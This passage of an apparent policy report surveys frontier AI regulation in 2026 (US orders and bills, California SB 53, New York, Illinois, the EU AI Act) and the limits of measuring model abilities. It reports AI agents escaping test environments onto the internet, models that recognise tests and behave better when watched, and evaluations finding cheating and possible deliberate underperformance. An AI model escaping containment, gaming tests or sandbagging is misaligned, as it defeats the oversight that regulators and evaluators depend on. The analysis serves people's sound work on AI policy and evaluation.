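The administration next sought another voluntary commitment. At the White House on 29 September, executives including Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which outlines four layers of safety controls. Trump described it as "self-policing and morally binding", according to The American Bazaar's *Trump creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to coordinate US AI strategy* (2026). Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them at the event.

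The same day, Trump ordered agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". CAISI has therefore become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, its third name in three years, though the pending bills keep the old initials. On 4 October Trump also created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate policy. The director of national intelligence leads it with help from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the federal personnel office, and none of the four leaders comes from NIST.

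### Bills in Congress

All of these American steps depend on orders, letters and agreements that a president can undo, as Trump did with the 2023 reporting duty. Only Congress can make them last, and its members' proposals range from a permanent laboratory with no new powers to compulsory testing.

| Proposal | Testing | Limit or penalty | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bills to put CAISI into law | Voluntary standards | None | None |
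| Obernolte and Trahan draft | Developers assess and publish their own risks | Up to $1 million a day | Block on state laws ends after three years |
| Hawley and Blumenthal bill | Compulsory federal programme | No release without taking part | Plan for permanent oversight due within 360 days |
| Cantwell framework | Continuous, by government and outside groups | Not yet decided | Closer oversight of dangerous models, with no thresholds yet |
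| Amodei proposal | Compulsory, by outsiders | Government could block risky training | Wait before a much stronger model helps build the next |

The House science committee voted unanimously on 25 June for a bill that would make CAISI permanent in law. The bill would authorise 20 million dollars a year from 2027 to 2032. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, called that "insufficient" and proposed 100 million, but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the centre would need. A Senate bill by Todd Young would also make CAISI permanent and have it write voluntary testing standards. Neither bill would require anyone to act on test results. Like the 1980 law on acid rain, they would build measurement capacity and leave any such requirement to later Congresses.

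Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a much broader draft in June. They first called it the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act and had renamed it the Frontier Act by September. Its main duties would apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers would have to publish how they decide whether a model poses a "catastrophic risk", which the draft defines as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in property damage. They would also have to explain how they protect their models from theft, respond to serious incidents and manage the dangers of using models internally. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that developers who break the safety requirements would face fines of up to $1 million a day.

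In return, the draft would stop states for three years from regulating how companies develop AI models, though states could still regulate how people use them. Brad Carson of the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation called this a "generational mistake" that would turn today's minimum standards into a maximum. OpenAI wants a similar bargain. Its June blueprint would copy recent state laws into federal law, override the states and strengthen CAISI, according to a summary by the Institute for Security and Technology (2026).

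The three-year limit is an unusual trigger because states get their powers back if Congress does nothing. Companies that dislike differing state laws would then have a reason to press for a lasting federal law, though they might equally press for a three-year extension.

Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced a stricter bill in 2025. It would require the Department of Energy to run a testing programme for advanced AI, and developers could not release a covered model without taking part. The department would also have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days. Of all the bills, this one comes closest to including a conventional trigger, because it sets a date for someone to propose a rule. Congress could still ignore the plan, as it ignored the Franklin Institute's draft law on boilers. In September 2026 the two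 senators pressed for a vote in a letter that said "Industry-led evaluations are not enough", according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate commerce committee, changed her position during 2026. Early in the year she co-sponsored Young's bill, which provides for voluntary standards. On 7 October she published a framework under which NIST would set standards for frontier models, government and outside groups would test the models continuously, and independent auditors would check that developers complied. Developers would have to report serious incidents, including any in which a model improves itself unsafely. The framework is not yet a bill. An aide told Roll Call that penalties could be civil or criminal but that members still had to work them out (*Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal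 testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026).

Her change of mind may not show that measurement led to regulation, because the Fable dispute, the break-ins by AI agents and public warnings from employees of Anthropic and OpenAI also came between the two plans. Hawley and Blumenthal's letter relied on the break-ins, not on any finding by CAISI. As with steamboats and smog, alarming events seem to have been the main reason the timetable changed, while the testing bodies gave legislators an institution to put in their bills.

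### Amodei's proposal and Sacks's reply

The most detailed plan for using test results to slow development came from a developer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei outlined a law that would make risk assessments and outside testing compulsory, put evaluators inside the laboratories, and let the government block training that it judged too risky. A developer with a much stronger model would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause, but he had called for a slowdown in September, with support from Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk.

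Under the June order, a high score leads to a request for access, whereas under Amodei's plan, a big enough jump in ability would automatically delay the next model. The government would have that waiting period to test the model and decide what to do. It is difficult to define "much stronger" so that two laboratories would agree on when the wait begins.

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture" (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, December 2026), a term for rules that established firms shape to suit themselves, usually at the expense of smaller rivals. The charge applies to some extent to compulsory audits and resident evaluators, which a company with billions in revenue can afford more easily than a new one can. A revenue threshold like the one in the Obernolte and Trahan draft would reduce that problem. The charge applies less to the waiting period, which would fall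 on whichever company was ahead, arguably Anthropic in November 2026, and give its rivals time to catch up.

### After the November elections

Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, had ruled out action on AI before the elections, and Trump had dismissed the idea of AI taking over the world as a "HOAX". Democrats then won both houses. *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), advice to clients from the law firm WilmerHale, expects the new majorities to ask what evaluations CAISI now carries out and whether staff changes have weakened its independence. It also warns companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments, which must be consistent with what they tell Congress and regulators. Such advice could make voluntary testing harder to expand just as more politicians take an interest in the results.

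By early December Congress had passed no limits on frontier AI, and the new members do not take their seats until January 2027. WilmerHale counts 55 Democratic senators, five short of the 60 votes that most legislation needs. A new law would therefore need some Republican support and either Trump's consent or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto.

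## Reporting laws and binding rules for AI in the American states and Europe

Several American states and the European Union had laws on frontier AI while Congress was still debating bills. California began with a reporting duty, partly to gather evidence for later rules. The EU worked in the opposite order, putting legal duties on developers while experts were still working out how to judge compliance. Many companies have to obey both the California and EU laws.

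### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California nearly adopted a stricter law first, SB 1047. It would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations at a cost of at least $100 million, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine sets of rules for frontier AI by the think tank CSIS. The bill would have required developers to have outside safety audits and a "kill switch" to shut a model down completely. Companies that rent out large computing clusters would have had to check who their customers were.

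When Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, he asked for more evidence and objected to the bill's design. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the large ones it covered, Michigan Public (2024) reported. According to Digital Trends, he also complained that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and so applied strict standards to even the basic functions of a large model. He wrote in his veto letter that the state should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

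Newsom then commissioned the report by Bommasani and colleagues, which took a "trust but verify" approach. In July 2025 Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 1047, expanded a smaller bill, SB 53, to follow that approach (*Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*). SB 53 became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026.

The expert report thus shaped the form of the law within months. But SB 53 keeps SB 1047's threshold of 10²⁶ operations and puts most of its duties on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so it does not cover small, specialised models. If SB 1047's narrow coverage had been Newsom's main objection, he should have objected to SB 53 too. The new law's lighter burden on companies seems to have mattered more.

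### What SB 53 requires

California's AI safety law requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, and to review it every year. The law defines catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Before releasing a new model, a developer must publish a transparency report covering the model's capabilities, intended uses, restrictions and risk assessment results, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*. Developers must disclose in the report whether outside evaluators took part, but they don't have to use any.

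Other information goes only to the state. Developers send the Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally. They must also report a "critical safety incident" to the office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life.

Under SB 53, California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a developer's failure to follow its own published framework. The law therefore does slightly more than require reporting. Because it holds developers to limits they choose themselves, a cautious company that commits to strict limits has more to lose than one that promises very little.

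Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that legislators weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry. They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and narrowed some categories of critical incident to events that actually cause harm. The final text also omitted a requirement for outside evaluation that had been added in July.

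### The first year of reports

In summer 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped from testing environments onto the open internet. SB 53 did not cover the OpenAI hack, and Wiener called the omission a mistake, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Under the final text, losing control of a model generally counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury. The late amendment requiring actual harm therefore probably excluded the kind of near miss that an early-warning system is meant to collect.

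A wider definition would have solved only part of the problem. Some of the agents had been at work for months before anyone noticed, and the 15-day reporting period starts only when the developer discovers an incident. A state that relies on company reports can learn only what the companies' own monitoring detects.

The public does not yet know how many incidents developers reported in the law's first year. The Office of Emergency Services will start publishing summaries in 2027, but Johnson (2025) explained in the news site CalMatters that these will be anonymised, so readers will not learn which models were involved. Anonymity may encourage companies to report honestly, but it also prevents customers and investors from reacting to a company's bad record, as investors seem to have done when British companies published their emissions.

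A 2025 grading by the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, provides a rough baseline for the quality of disclosures. According to CSIS, it found that only three of seven leading firms reported substantive testing for dangers such as biological or cyber terrorism. A comparable grading of the reports published under SB 53 could show whether disclosures improved. Even a clear improvement would not all be due to the law, because companies were also under growing pressure to test more during 2026.

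The fullest assessment so far is *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report of November 2026. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) consider SB 53 a critical first step, but they think California still has to strengthen its system for evaluating models, make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates AI research. They list basic choices that will determine how the law works, such as which companies it should cover, how detailed the frameworks should be and how officials should sort through incident reports.

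So the state had acquired a legal right to some information but did not yet have much ability to check it. Singer and colleagues are sympathetic to the law. Singer and several other contributors helped write the 2025 report behind it, one contributor now works for the Office of Emergency Services, and another has joined Anthropic. These ties make the weaknesses they list more convincing than their overall support for the law.

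### California's steps towards binding rules

Newsom issued an order on 18 September 2026 that revived much of what he had vetoed. The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) gave state agencies until 16 November to advise on four changes:

- placing outside verification organisations inside the laboratories to carry out regular audits
- having outsiders verify the frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments
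- requiring a kill switch, with repeated checks that it works
- adding loss-of-control incidents to those that companies must report.

The agencies published their advice on 18 November. They recommend that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Companies would need verified plans for containing and shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. Applying the standards to all AI companies would partly answer Newsom's 2024 objection about small models.

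None of this is law yet. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reported that Xavier Becerra, who succeeds Newsom in January, has promised to move quickly on legislation. One group that works on auditing wanted Newsom to call a special session of the legislature instead.

#### Data, events or politics

The September order cites the hacks, apparent attempts by individuals to make biological weapons with AI, calls from industry leaders for stricter rules, and the lack of federal action as its reasons. It cites no findings from documents filed under SB 53. The November announcement likewise points to "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped their test environments. The Office of Emergency Services advised on the recommendations, so its confidential files may have had some influence, but there is no public sign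 of it.

Events explain the timing much better. A CSIS analysis running to June 2026 found that the kill switch had lost support and that none of the newer state bills it examined contained one. Within three months, Newsom was asking how to require one. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Orders California Agencies to Develop New AI Safety Plans* (2026) attributes his change of mind to public alarm over the hacks and catastrophic risks more generally.

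Politics made it easier for Newsom to act. He is a likely candidate for president in 2028, and in April, well before the hacks, Axios' *California cements its role as the national testing ground for AI rules* (2026) described him as positioning himself as Trump's opposite on AI. Opposition from companies had also softened. OpenAI fought SB 1047, but by August it wanted California to expand the safeguards in SB 53, according to Chen's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (2026).

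SB 53 helped shape the proposals. It had already made companies produce frameworks and risk assessments that auditors could examine, and its narrow definition of an incident gave officials a specific fault to correct. These benefits of legislating early came from the law's structure, not from the evidence it was supposed to generate.

The law also does little to trigger new limits. From 2027 the state's technology department must advise every year on whether to update the definitions of who is covered, but no one has to consider a limit, whatever the results or the number of incidents. The governor's order, not this law, set the deadline that worked in 2026.

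California is still building the capacity to carry out audits. In September Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a system for certifying independent verification organisations, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors. A California Senate press release describes the SB 813 system as voluntary, and neither law requires developers to hire a verifier or auditor. The certification criteria are not due until May 2027. If the legislature made audits compulsory before then, developers would have to use auditors whom the state had not yet begun to approve. News From The States' *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) adds that lawmakers are still learning what evaluators do.

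The federal government could stop state AI laws. In December 2025, President Trump signed an order that set up a task force to challenge them in court and outlined ways to withhold federal money from states with burdensome ones.

### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois adopted laws similar to California's SB 53. New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, three months before California acted, but Governor Kathy Hochul signed it only in December, after negotiating changes that brought it close to SB 53. An early draft required outside evaluation, but legislators removed the requirement after fierce opposition. New York gives developers less time to report incidents than California does. It is also setting up an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee developers, so it is adding staff as well as a reporting duty.

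Illinois went further by requiring outside evaluation. Its legislature had approved the law by June 2026, apparently before the summer's hacks became public and before any reporting law could have produced much evidence. Alarm over the hacks therefore cannot explain every move towards audits.

| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law adopted | September 2025 | December 2025 | 2026 | June 2024 |
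| Outside evaluation | Optional | Optional | Compulsory | In a voluntary code, with exceptions |
| Deadline for reporting most incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 15 days | 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Deadline if life is in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Comparing Illinois with California probably won't show whether audits make disclosures more honest, because a developer is unlikely to prepare a different safety framework for each state. If audits in Illinois improve a company's reports, readers in California will probably benefit too, and the comparison will show no difference.

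### The EU's duties on powerful models

The EU's AI Act requires all providers of "general-purpose" models, which people can use for many tasks, to keep technical documentation and have a copyright policy. If a model poses a "systemic risk", its provider must also evaluate it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents, and protect it against theft and attack.

The EU AI Act presumes systemic risk if training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Computing power is only a proxy for danger, and European officials can also designate smaller models. In May 2026, the research group Epoch AI counted three models above 10²⁶ operations and around fifteen between the two thresholds, according to CSIS, so the EU threshold covers roughly six times as many models as the American one.

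The EU also counts more kinds of events as serious incidents, including serious cybersecurity breaches, disruption of critical infrastructure and violations of fundamental rights. An AI agent's break-in to another company's systems could therefore be reportable in the EU even if nobody was hurt, provided the law covered the model.

These duties are binding, since a company can be fined for leaving a serious risk unaddressed. But evaluation and incident reporting are also forms of measurement, and the Act doesn't specify which tests a model must pass or how much risk is too much. After passing the Act, the EU asked experts to work out how companies should measure and control their risks.

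#### The code of practice

Independent experts drafted the resulting Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI, with comments from companies, researchers and campaigners. Companies can show that they comply with the Act by following the code or by other means. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

The hardest argument was over outside evaluation. Companies objected that the Act did not require it. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chaired the group on reducing risks, replied that they should not "grade their own homework". The final code requires outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already considered safe or the company cannot find suitable experts. The second exception is a sign that qualified evaluators were scarce and that writing the requirement first did not immediately produce more of them.

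The code was also late. The Act required it by 2 May 2025, but it came out on 10 July, just over three weeks before the duties took effect on 2 August. The Act gave the European Commission no power to enforce those duties for another year, and models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the Act's separate rules on high-risk uses such as recruitment, largely because technical standards were not ready. A government that sets rules before it can judge compliance may have to postpone them.

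#### How the AI Office gets evaluations

The Commission's AI Office supervises these models. Companies that signed the safety chapter send the office their frameworks and a report on each new model, including the evaluation results. The office should therefore see more than it would from Californian transparency reports, but outside researchers may see less because companies can keep much of this material from the public.

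The office can demand documents under the Act, so it does not depend entirely on what companies choose to send. It can also test a model itself, or appoint experts to do so, if the documents are not enough to judge compliance or if a panel of independent scientists warns of a systemic risk. The testers get access to the model and, if necessary, its source code.

Under the Act's timetable, the Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can require a company to reduce a risk, restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market, and can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of 20 billion euros, the maximum fine is 600 million euros, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

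### Did having rules first build measurement capacity?

The Act gave the EU a legal right to examine a model even when its developer doesn't want to share it, a power that Britain's AI Security Institute and CAISI both lack. It also created the scientific panel and gave the AI Office a reason to buy expertise. In 2025 the office invited bids for contracts worth about 9 million euros to help assess dangers such as biological weapons, hacking and loss of control.

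That is still far less than Britain spends every year on its institute, which has built well-regarded tests without any law to enforce. Britain has been stronger than Europe on staff and methods but weaker on legal access. The European duty probably helped create demand for evaluation, but a government can fund testing without such a duty, and having one does not guarantee enough funding.

The EU's AI Act, like its ban on hormone-disrupting pesticides, committed officials to finding a method, and the method arrived late. Sweden could take the Commission to court over the pesticide delay. A country or company that thinks the AI Office is too passive may find it harder to sue, because the Act gives the office wide discretion over when to test a model.

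### The case against each order

*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), argues that transparency alone is not enough. ARI pointed out that several companies had already said in 2025 that their models posed increased biological risks, and several had found people using their models for cyberattacks. On this view, the evidence was available before SB 53 took effect, and waiting for more mainly caused delay. SB 1047 would have required audits and a kill switch from the start. California may now adopt them, but not before 2027. SB 1047 might not have prevented the cyberattacks, but its auditors could have started learning the job two years earlier.

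The American Enterprise Institute defends California's order, arguing that the technology changes faster than detailed rules can follow. Singer and colleagues add that a premature response can entrench policies that don't work. The reporting laws were also the ones that states could pass. CSIS observes that the stricter bills failed, while those that passed mostly matched what leading companies already did. Enacting a modest law may be more useful than proposing a strong bill that a governor vetoes, although a law that matches existing practice also changes less.

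Critics of the European order can point to its vague duties, the year without enforcement, and the code that defines compliance, which came late and which the supervised companies helped to shape. Supporters can reply that the EU already had legal duties when the risks became more obvious, so it did not have to begin by persuading a legislature. That helped greatly when the EPA tightened the limit on lead and when the EU charged ships for carbon. It will matter for AI only if the Commission is willing to use its powers against large American companies.

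The comparison cannot settle the argument, partly because the two systems developed together, as CSIS concludes. Bommasani worked on both the California report and the European code, Bengio supported SB 1047 before helping to write the code, and the same few companies lobbied in both places. A company that tests a model to meet the European rules can also use the results in California, so better reports there might be due to the European rules.

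The laws are also very new. By December 2026, SB 53 had been in force for eleven months and the EU's duties for sixteen, but the Commission had been able to enforce the EU duties for only four. American decisions on acid rain and drinking water typically took about ten years. Even a large effect on catastrophic risk would not be visible after so short a time, because the laws aim to prevent events that are expected to be very rare. Researchers will learn sooner whether companies report incidents and whether regulators follow them up, beginning with California's first summary in 2027.

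## Whether frontier AI can be measured well enough for rules

The Californian and European laws both depend on someone being able to tell which AI models are dangerous. This is harder than inspecting boilers was, because an iron boiler changed little in the week after its test, the damage from a burst was well known, and a boiler did not perform differently under inspection.

After an AI model is tested, a developer or customer can change what it does by training it further or connecting it to other software. The worst harms that the laws address, such as an attack that kills dozens of people, may never have happened. Evaluators may therefore have no real cases to check their scores against, whereas seismologists had explosions of known yield. A model may also act differently if it detects that it is being tested.

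### How fast abilities grow

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures their abilities by a "time horizon", which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced. It is the time that people typically need for tasks that a model completes half the time. METR times human experts on a set of tasks, mostly in software, has the model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve to the results. One way to write the curve is

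p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

Here p is the probability that the model completes a task that takes a person t hours, b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon, the task length at which p is one half. If b were 1, a model with a 20-hour horizon would complete 5-hour tasks 80 per cent of the time.

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (20 November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. They also reported that capabilities are getting harder to measure. The table compares growth over three periods if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months or every 7 months, the slower rate METR originally found for 2019 to 2025.

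| Period | Doublings at 3.6 months | Growth at 3.6 months | Growth at 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 0.27 | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |
| One year | 3.3 | 10 times | 3.3 times |
| Five years | 16.7 | About 100,000 times | About 380 times |

The five-year figure is not a believable forecast, since it would turn 27 hours into more than a thousand working years. But even at the slower rate, a government that chose its tests at the start of a five-year cycle, as the EPA does for drinking water, would end up with results for a kind of model no longer in use. California requires developers to review their safety frameworks annually, and at the current rate the horizon grows tenfold between reviews. It grows much less during the 30 days of early access under the June order.

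Tests also have to get longer as models improve. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) included 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the rest. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing two specialists on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of work and could easily cost over a million dollars. That is a lot for a nonprofit but a small part of what Britain spends on its institute. Time may be the bigger constraint, because each attempt occupies a specialist for most of a week.

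The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than any single score. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for errors in the human timings. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, but a plausible systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a reported 27 hours could be anything from 12 to 62. A model near a rule's cut-off could therefore be on either side of it. But a factor of 2.3 is only about four months of progress at the current rate, so a government that spent a year removing the error would lose more than it gained.

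Hours are also an uneven scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A limit of "twice the current horizon" would therefore allow a large advance at some points on the scale and a small one at others.

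METR's tasks may not represent ordinary work either. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons inferred from METR's results with figures that OpenAI and Google published about work inside their companies. At an 80 per cent success rate, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios are rough, because Naam had to convert a different index into hours and the companies' tasks were messier than METR's. How much the gap matters for regulation depends on the danger. A hacker can usually tell whether a break-in worked, so METR's checkable tasks are probably a better guide to hacking than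 to work that needs judgment.

### What a score depends on

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games without instructions, so the player must work out the rules and the goal. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every game, but the leading AI models scored under 1 per cent. In November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent, but only with a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models, as Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026*. On the foundation's standard setup, the same model scored 70.3 per cent.

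The setup is the software that shows the game to the model, carries out the model's moves and controls how much it remembers from one move to the next. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the standard setup lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported in July that an older model, GPT-5.6, scored three times as high when the software also kept the model's earlier reasoning and condensed long records.

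A law that applied to every model scoring above 80 per cent would cover GPT-6.2 Astra on one setup and exempt it on the other. It would also give companies a reason to argue for their lower scores, even though they prefer the higher ones when selling a product. OpenAI's launch announcement for the earlier GPT-6 Astra highlighted a score of 99.9 per cent, while ARC Prize recorded both that score and a score of 62.7 per cent on its standard setup, according to EconoTimes (2026).

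A regulator could write the test setup into the rule, as Congress did in 1852 when it specified the water pressure inspectors should use to test boilers. That would make results comparable, but a criminal can use whatever setup works best. Testers looking for dangerous abilities therefore have to search for the best setup themselves, and two competent teams may not find the same one.

Results also depend on how many attempts a model gets, and the figure a regulator needs depends on the rule. A hospital that lets a model adjust medicine doses needs to know how often the model fails, while an attacker may need only one success. If a model can break into a particular system on one attempt in ten, and the attempts are independent, it has an 88 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts (1 − 0.9²⁰). Reporting only the 10 per cent figure would be accurate but could mislead officials.

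### Models that recognise tests

An AI model can learn to recognise a test without anyone intending it, whereas Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to detect an emissions test. Test scenarios for AI are often a little too neat, or offer a suspiciously convenient chance to misbehave. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham and colleagues, 2025) found that leading models could distinguish tests from ordinary use much better than chance, though not as well as people could. Developers' reports on models released in late 2025 describe models remarking during a test that they seemed to be in one.

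In some experiments, models misbehaved more often when researchers made them less likely to treat the situation as a test. Their good behaviour in those experiments was therefore partly a response to being tested. But a model that recognises a test may still behave as it would anywhere else.

Evaluators have some ways to check whether a model is doing badly on purpose. METR did this for GPT-5 before OpenAI released it in 2025. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes using AI to review the model's written reasoning and asking OpenAI a list of questions about whether the results could be misleading. METR concluded that deliberate underperformance was unlikely, though the review found many cases of cheating. It also said that extending the approach to more capable models would take considerable work. The method depends on the developer's cooperation and on how accurately the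 model's written reasoning reflects the way it reached its answers.

Because of these problems, tests are better at showing that a model is dangerous than that it is safe. A model that writes working attack software during a test has that ability, whether or not it detected that it was being tested. If it fails or refuses, it may lack the ability, the testers may have used a poor setup, or it may have held back.

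### Training compute as a proxy

Lawmakers have avoided some of these difficulties by using training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that went into training a model. For a common type of language model, a rough formula is

operations = 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the pieces of text the model learns from. Training a model with 300 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take about 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations. That is above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ and below California's of 10²⁶.

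A developer can calculate training compute before training starts, long before anyone could test the finished model. The result doesn't depend on the test setup, and the model cannot influence it. Very large training runs are also hard to hide. Carpenter and Ezell (2024) point out in *An FDA for AI?* that companies renting out computing power may be able to see such a run even if the developer does not report it. The threshold also spares small companies from duties meant for a handful of large ones.

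But compute is only a proxy for what a model can do, and the relationship between the two is changing. On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that the company had trained most of that year's Claude models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) adds that many used considerably less. Outsiders had generally assumed that the models took much more compute. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the same day that better algorithms accounted for many of the recent gains in ability, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

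Most of that year's Claude models would therefore fall below the threshold in California's law, which New York's closely resembles. Counting the later stages of training would not change this, because Anthropic's figure reportedly includes them already. The company has not published a list of which models fall below the threshold. In the forum thread *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the commenter Vladimir Nesov guesses that Opus 4.5 to 4.8 do, possibly along with Opus 5.0, while Fable, Mythos and probably Opus 5.5 are above it. If that is right, California's law still covers Anthropic, because it has trained at least one model above the threshold, but the requirement to publish a report on each new frontier model would not apply to several very capable ones. The law would not cover a rival that matched those models without ever training one above the threshold.

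McCandlish also said that an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, fell outside regulation because the rules relied on the 10²⁶ threshold alone. California's plan to widen its definition of an incident would not bring such a case under regulation unless the state also changed which models its rules cover.

The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ should cover many of the models that California's misses, and European officials can designate others that fall below it. Anthropic has recommended the same figure for large developers since June. McCandlish thinks Anthropic trains more efficiently than most of its competitors, so he expects the lower threshold to affect it more than them. That expectation makes Anthropic's recommendation more credible.

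A lower compute threshold would not stay adequate for long. At Barnett's slowest estimated rate of efficiency improvement, developers would need about 2.1 years to achieve with 10²⁵ operations what now takes 10²⁶. At the fastest rate, they would need about seven months, which is less time than a legislature usually takes to amend a law.

#### Training loss

Another possible measure is pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts text before it is trained to solve problems and act as an assistant. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November that each laboratory set itself limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross a limit until it could better understand and monitor its models.

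Kaplan replied that loss misses what models learn in the later stages. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the figures, which use an internal Anthropic version of a general index of ability:

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

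A lower loss means better prediction, so a loss limit between 0.88 and 0.90 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Kaplan worries that such a limit would also push laboratories to rely more on later training, which may be less safe. He would rather combine an ability score for the finished model, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. All three are harder to measure than compute or loss, and the ability score may depend on the test setup, as ARC-AGI-3 scores do.

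### Approving models or regulating conduct

Approval regulation places the greatest demands on measurement. Carpenter and Ezell define it as a system in which a firm must test a product before taking a further step, such as selling it, and a regulator decides from the results whether the firm may proceed. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medicines this way, and several people have proposed an equivalent for AI.

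The FDA has advantages that an AI regulator would lack. A drug is a particular molecule that stays the same after approval. Toxicologists know many of the ways drugs do harm, such as by damaging the liver, and can count cases. If none of 3,000 patients in a trial suffers a certain side effect, statisticians can be 95 per cent confident that it affects fewer than about 1 in 1,000. Nobody can run 3,000 independent trials of whether a model causes a catastrophe. Carpenter and Ezell add that testers mostly look for dangers they have already imagined. For example, American regulators ran stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis but did not test for a large enough fall in house prices.

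It is also unclear when a regulator should approve a model. Thieves could steal a model before its release, which is an argument for requiring approval before training, but at that point there is no model to test. If customers modify an approved model, the regulator has to decide how much modification makes it a new one.

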